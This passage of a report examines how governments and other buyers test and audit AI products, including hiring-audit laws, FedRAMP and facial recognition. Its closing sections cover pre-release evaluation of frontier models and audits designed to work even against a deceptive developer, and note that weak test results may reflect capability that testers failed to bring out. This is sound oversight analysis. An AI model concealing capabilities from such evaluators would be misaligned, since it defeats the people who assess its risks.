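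A third set of rules comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy from. Its new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated checks of a product's truthfulness, bias and safety and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any change that makes the product materially less truthful or worse at its job. An earlier draft let the government keep its test questions secret until after the check, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Such secrecy keeps a vendor from tuning its product to the questions.

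The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms. This helps buyers, because standard AI terms commonly disclaim any promise that the product works. But the clause gives agencies the right to test products without requiring them to do so. It covers only products in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a material feature and handles government data, so it would not cover a weapon scanner or a sepsis score.

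All three sets of rules bind only federal agencies. The buyers in the earlier cases were states, cities, schools, companies, hospitals and foreign governments, so none of these rules would have applied to them.

### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act applies to sellers as well as users, and to private buyers as well as public ones. Its list of high-risk uses includes decisions about welfare benefits, hiring, education and some kinds of policing. The maker of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions, and keep technical records that regulators can inspect.

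For most of the listed uses, the maker assesses the system itself and declares that it complies. The law requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside check. A buyer will therefore get the seller's own figures in a standard form, with legal penalties if they are false, which is more than American cities get but is not verification.

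These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers change them significantly, although those that public authorities use have a separate, later deadline. A maker can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even in a listed area, because it does only a narrow or preparatory task.

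The EU's and OMB's testing duties also leave out software that only follows rules written by people, because neither definition of AI includes it. Australia's Robodebt averaged income by such a rule, so a government could repeat it today without triggering either set of duties. A test on 300 files would still expose the error.

### Medical devices and their recalls

The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, but most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does the testing and the FDA reviews the evidence. Clearance often requires no study of patients. A 2024 paper in Nature Medicine found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized.

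In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in JAMA Health Forum that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 cleared AI devices, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalls involved devices without clinical validation.

Part of that pattern may have other causes. Big companies with widely used devices made most of the recalls, and a fault is more likely to be found in a device that thousands of hospitals use. A recall can also be a software fix for a fault that harmed nobody. But a trial in a few hospitals could have caught the kind of faults that appear in the first year. The low total of 60 recalled devices is not reassuring either, because a device that misses cases without anyone noticing may never be recalled.

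Some products do not go through FDA review. The agency does not enforce its requirements for most tests that a laboratory develops for its own use, as Theranos did, and Congress exempted some decision-support software of the kind described in the section on sepsis alerts.

### Good scores and wrongful arrests

The most rigorous public test of any AI product on sale is probably the facial recognition test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal laboratory. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on millions of photographs that the developers have never seen, then publishes each developer's error rates. The test has run continuously since 2017. The best products now find the right person in a collection of millions of mugshots more than 99% of the time.

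Police have arrested innocent people after facial recognition searches. In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search of the state's database had matched a dim still from a security camera to his old driving licence photograph. The match report stated that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen only the video of the theft.

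NIST had tested similar facial recognition software, but its best-known results came from clear, well-lit, front-facing pictures. Las Vegas police, by contrast, often searched with unsuitable photographs. NIST has also measured how accuracy drops on poor images, but a buyer who looks only at the top of the ranking will miss this.

The size of the database also matters. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Michigan's database held about 49 million photographs, so a search of it would produce about 49 false matches, whether or not the thief's picture was there. If it was not, every match is wrong, and each is someone who looks like the thief. A witness who then sees one of those faces in a line-up is likely to pick it, so the line-up adds little independent evidence.

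Error rates also differ by race. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps, so a police force could have used the results to choose a better product.

NIST tests only the software, not the detective, the camera or the line-up. Participation is voluntary, and a developer may sell a different version from the one it submitted. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or a line-up that came from one. A police force could have learned that it needed such a rule by running its whole procedure on solved cases, without telling the detectives the answers, and counting how often it identified the wrong person.

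### Forms and standards

Most cities and states have no testing rules of their own and rely on documents. In 2025 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published a voluntary standard for them, IEEE 3119-2025. It guides a public buyer through defining the problem, planning, inviting bids, evaluating vendors, negotiating and monitoring the contract. It also gives staff a structure for questioning a vendor's answers, which many lack. But the standard doesn't involve testing any product or set a minimum score, so a buyer can follow it fully and still end up judging the vendor's own evidence.

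Vendors can provide little of that evidence even on the form that American cities use most, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most of the 39 completed forms gave no performance results. They also scored the answers to the form's 23 questions on a three-point scale. Sixteen forms got full marks for explaining what the product was for, but 22 got the lowest mark for describing the data behind it. One vendor described its training material as "tens of thousands of images". Some left the question about responsible AI blank or supplied a broken link. When vendors did give numbers, these were often about business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports, which does not measure whether the reports were right.

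The researchers' 19 interviews, with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, help explain this. Vendors wanted the form to win customers, while agencies wanted it to help them judge quality, and the same public document could not easily do both. Not every agency wanted the detail, and one official cared about how the AI solved the problem, not about the technology. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate. The researchers worked as volunteers in the coalition, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh about its form. They want independent audits, trial runs and direct testing to follow the form.

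The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) proposes requiring the forms before a state awards or renews a contract. That would produce more forms, but vendors would still have the reasons they gave for saying little, such as fear of competitors and not knowing how a supplier built the underlying model. The forms would be more useful if they required a numerical test result, the data behind it and the name of whoever ran the test, and if the buyer could reject incomplete answers.

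In the same analysis, 77% of the provisions in AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah were standard boilerplate, and only 2.4% concerned fairness or accountability. Some of the contracts run for more than ten years.

### Cost, delay and missing staff

Testing costs are hardest on small buyers. The federation puts the median state AI contract at about $1 million. The largest test in the table above takes 650 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $65,000, or 6.5% of that price. The same test would cost about three times the $20,500 that Plainfield paid for its first year of PredPol, and no city will spend that much to test a product. But Plainfield could have asked the company for forecasts of a past month, made without that month's data, and checked them against its own crime reports in an afternoon. Tests are expensive when people must judge each case.

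Sellers also object to buyers' demands. The GSA received more than 75 comments on its draft AI clause. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) quotes the software company Palantir calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for other companies' models that it does not control. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government by other routes. A buyer can test the finished product without settling who should fix a faulty model, though Palantir has a point on that question. A threat to leave puts more pressure on a single town than on the federal government.

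Delay is a fair objection to testing, since each month a hospital spends testing a good sepsis alert is a month without it. A silent pilot shortens the delay, because the hospital installs the system with its alerts off and can switch them on as soon as it passes. The vendor of an AI product may also replace the model before the test ends, so the buyer can keep its test cases secret and run them again on each new version. This is quick when a computer can mark the answers, as with fraud flags on transactions that staff have already checked, but slow when a clinician has to read thousands of summaries.

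Lack of staff is the hardest problem for an agency to solve on its own. FedScoop reported that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small federal body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, cited funding and staffing as pressures on its work, including on AI. Local governments often have nobody who can judge a vendor's statistics.

Buyers can share the work of testing. A police force can read NIST's face recognition test results for free, and similar laboratories could measure the sensitivity of weapon scanners or the error rate of AI note-takers once for everyone. Each buyer would still need a short local check, since its photographs, patients or pupils may differ from the laboratory's. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which governments tell one another how a product has performed.

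Joint purchasing also spreads the cost. One state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and towns can use without repeating the process. The federation warns that this ties many governments to the same terms, even if the terms are bad. A weak test can also affect many buyers, as with Ontario's list of approved note-takers, which doctors across the province could buy from. But if the lead buyer tests properly and the contract lets it publish the results, a town with no specialists can read them before signing. If no results exist yet, the town can wait until someone produces them.

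## Independent audits of systems already sold or in use

A town that waits for someone else's test results depends on auditors who examine products already on the market. There are five kinds of these auditors.

| Auditor | Example | Access | Who pays | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public auditor | Ontario's auditor general, on AI note-takers | Official records | Taxpayers | Nobody, though the agency replies in public |
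| Academics | Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis alert | Their own hospital's records | Universities and grants | Nobody |
| Journalists | The Markup, on PredPol in Plainfield | Leaked data and public records | The newsroom | Nobody |
| Commercial assessors | Firms that audit hiring software | What the client supplies | Usually the company under audit | Depends on the law |
| Specialist evaluators | METR, on general-purpose AI models | The model, on the developer's terms | Donors or a government | Usually nobody |

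The value of an audit depends on access, payment and consequences. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To check a claim about accuracy, an auditor needs only the system's outputs and a record of what happened, which is why the Michigan and Plainfield studies never needed the sellers' code. To check a claim about security, the auditor has to see how the system is built, because an outsider who fails to break in has learned little about whether someone else could.

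Payment matters because an auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) found that these firms systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

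### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks applicants and "substantially assists" the decision. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose writers carry out these audits, the auditor may not have helped to build, sell or use the tool and may have no financial interest in the companies that do. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

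An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 has to report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

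Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had filed audits by September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action. It also found employers avoiding the tools altogether. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection, with 116 audits found by November 2024, but these came in 44 reports posted by only 31 organizations.

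Nobody can say how many employers broke the law. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit, and each company decides for itself whether it needs one. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, because a missing audit might mean that the employer is ignoring the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a bad ratio could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination case.

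### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.90, but another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If x is the number of unknowns, the true selection rate for women lies between

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x).

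The women's selection rate is then between 45 ÷ 130 and 75 ÷ 130, or 35% and 58%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio from 0.69 to 1.15. When the researchers did this calculation for audits that stated the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every unknown applicant belongs to the same group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

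About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual hiring, and in at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 whatever the tool does. An employer may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell whether that data includes any of the employer's own applicants.

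Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Such a ratio may indicate discrimination, but the law did not require anyone to act on it.

Most audits of hiring software don't determine whether the tool picks good workers, and even perfect data wouldn't change that. Software that scored applicants at random would easily pass such an audit.

### The city's enforcement

The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and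 found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same public documents and found at least 17 potential problems, which shows how much a check depends on who does it. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had the resources only to respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it would not look into why complaints were so rare, proactively search for violations, or commit to fully investigating those the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

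The comptroller has had similar trouble with the city's own use of AI. A follow-up report criticized the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026). A city spokesman said the latest annual list included a record number of tools.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

The federal government set up a programme called FedRAMP in 2011 to check the security of each cloud service once for all agencies, before they keep sensitive data on it. The company selling the service hires and pays an accredited assessor, an agency that wants the service reviews the assessment, and FedRAMP's staff do the final review.

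In 2026 ProPublica described FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In 2020 the reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They never got diagrams they considered adequate, even for email, the first of many services in the product. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they ended the process. A new team restarted it in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because so many agencies were already using it, as the rules allowed during the review. By then a refusal would have disrupted the Justice Department and much of the defence industry.

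The paid assessors' role is disputed, and the evidence against them is one unnamed person's account of private conversations. That person, a former FedRAMP reviewer, told ProPublica that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve something it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied every diagram required. Coalfire declined to answer. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that the government had no standard for the diagrams.

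There is stronger evidence that FedRAMP expected clients' payments to assessors to distort official findings. It encouraged assessors to tell its staff in confidence what they were unwilling to put in reports that their clients would read. Buyers see only the official report, so an assessor who can be frank only in private is not independent in the sense they need. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, denies that the system creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors and says assessors should raise problems formally. Assessors also face some pressure from FedRAMP, which put Kratos on a corrective plan.

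FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its smallest in a decade. It says its job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, so agencies that can't do their own assessments have to rely on the paid ones.

### Rhombus Power's forecasts

In these cases, outsiders could at least read a published audit or interview the reviewers. They have much less information about a system that forecasts wars for military clients.

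Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, sells AI that it says has predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Its best-known claim is that it forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the platform had done so "months in advance almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defence minister in a letter that it was accurate within 12 hours. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concluded in *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (October 2026) that the company often failed to deliver what it advertised.

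That conclusion rests on military assessments, emails, and accounts from officials and former employees. The emails show Roy asking Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who advised the company, to help get it "fully funded" by Special Operations Command. Records also show that military officials told Rhombus staff several times to stop going around official contracting channels. Staff at one or more commands believed the company was using its connections to cover up product failures.

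In a lawsuit, a former vice president makes the more serious allegations that Rhombus mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products for foreign customers could do, and that it failed to report foreign contacts. Rhombus says an outside law firm investigated and found no evidence to corroborate them. Readers cannot check the law firm's work either, and POGO does not treat the lawsuit's claims as proven.

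Government contracts do not show whether Rhombus Power's forecasts are good. The company had a five-year Pentagon contract with a ceiling of $200 million, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department*. That ceiling is the most the government may spend, not what it has spent. DIU's *Rhombus Power Inc*, a page by the Pentagon unit that brings commercial technology into the military, records that a Rhombus platform went into use in 2020 to help with planning, budgeting and similar decisions. Using the platform for those purposes does not test whether the company can foresee an invasion.

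### Why 25,000 correct predictions may mean nothing

Suppose a forecasting company announces that 25,000 of its 32,000 predictions, or 78%, came true. Whether that is impressive depends on the questions, because someone with no knowledge of the world can do better on some of them.

| Type of question | Strategy that needs no knowledge | Correct out of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Will an event with a base rate of 1% happen? | Always say no | 31,680 |
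| Will an event with a base rate of 22% happen? | Always say no | 24,960 |
| Will an event with a base rate of 50% happen? | Toss a coin | 16,000 |
| Which of ten equally likely things will happen? | Pick any | 3,200 |

A score of 25,000 would be terrible for rare events such as missile launches but remarkable for questions with two equally likely outcomes.

The total may also count nearly the same prediction many times. A company that forecasts every day whether fighting will break out in each of 30 places reaches 32,000 forecasts in less than three years. If a border stays quiet for six months, about 180 forecasts of "no fighting" all come true for the same reason. Somebody also has to decide what counts as fighting, and if the company does so after the event, it can count a forecast of "rising tension" as correct almost whatever happens.

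Scoring rules deal with part of this. In the Brier score, the forecaster states a probability p for each event, and the outcome o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of

(p − o)²,

so lower is better. On events with a 1% base rate, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. One who says 20% every time can point to a raised risk before every single attack, but scores 0.046, nearly five times worse. To see whether a system adds anything, the auditor compares it with the baseline:

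skill = 1 − (system's score ÷ baseline's score).

A skill of zero means the system does no better than always predicting the base rate, and a system that scored 0.005 here would have a skill of about 0.49.

An auditor cannot score a single success like the Ukraine forecast this way. A system that raised an alarm in half of all weeks would have an even chance of flagging the right one. The auditor would need a copy of the forecast dated by someone outside the company, along with every other invasion warning the system gave. The forecast would also have to improve on public reporting, because by early December 2021 newspapers were already covering American intelligence warnings that Russia might invade in early 2022.

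A company can have its forecasts audited without revealing its methods. It could encrypt each forecast on the day it is made, leave the file with a third party, and release the key once the outcome is known. If the forecasts are classified, a government auditor with clearance could score them and publish only the overall results and the scoring rules.

### The watchdog's view of Pentagon AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has more access to the Pentagon than reporters do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and a strategy issued that January gives priority to speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office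 overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized posts, which works out to one person for every 126 reported uses.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects included weapons that recognize targets. The ten cases were chosen from 378, so they cannot give a rate for the whole department. The answers also concern rules and monitoring, so they do not show how well the systems work, including whether a weapon picks the right target.

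GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked the Pentagon to define who does what in its forum for responsible AI and to address the staff shortage. It also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar problems, a request auditors make when advice alone has not been enough. After a separate review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO asked only that the agencies systematically collect the lessons they had learned, and all four agreed.

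### General-purpose models before release

Makers of chatbots and AI agents face a different kind of audit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American non-profit, test some of the most capable models before the public can use them. They look at whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how much it can do without supervision, and whether its safeguards hold. The claim under test is often that a model cannot do something dangerous, so the developer benefits if the tester finds too little capability, the reverse of the usual problem. A weak result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out.

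Developers decide how much access outside evaluators get. METR's account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is unusually open about the terms. METR could read some of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI responded to a list of assumptions that METR could not check itself. METR's conclusion that the model was unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks therefore relied partly on what OpenAI told it. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

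ProPublica reports that federal agencies have been able to get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents under agreements made in 2025. But almost none of the available evaluations help an ordinary buyer. Testing whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons doesn't measure how often it gets a benefits claimant's entitlement wrong, and FedRAMP covers only security.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of the leading developers. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The proposal makes the first level the baseline for all such developers and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced. The level measures how thorough the audit was, and a model can do badly in a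 level-four audit, so buyers would have to learn not to read the level as a rating of the product.

### Secrets, badges and cost

An auditor can measure errors without seeing how a product works, so companies' objection that audits expose trade secrets is weak for claims about accuracy. Where auditors need to look inside, as with cloud security, a confidentiality agreement can cover the design as long as it does not cover the verdict. METR's terms covered more than the design. Where the results are sensitive, as with Evolv's knife tests, the auditor can still publish the totals.

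Some critics worry that companies will use audits as endorsements. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its New York audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when they had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. None of its published audits recorded a failure, though clients with bad results may not have published them. The researchers want employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency in a standard format, on a public site that keeps old versions, because some New York employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Companies could still boast about their audits, but readers could check the claims against the figures.

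A small employer that rents its software and has hired 40 people can fairly object to the cost of an audit. It can hardly produce meaningful statistics alone, which is why New York allows pooled data. But employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups equally at one company may not do so at another. The vendor could pay for one large audit that reports results at several cut-offs, with the auditor assigned and paid through a central fund, as in Gujarat. Each employer would then only need to check which cut-off it uses and whether its applicants resemble those in the audit.
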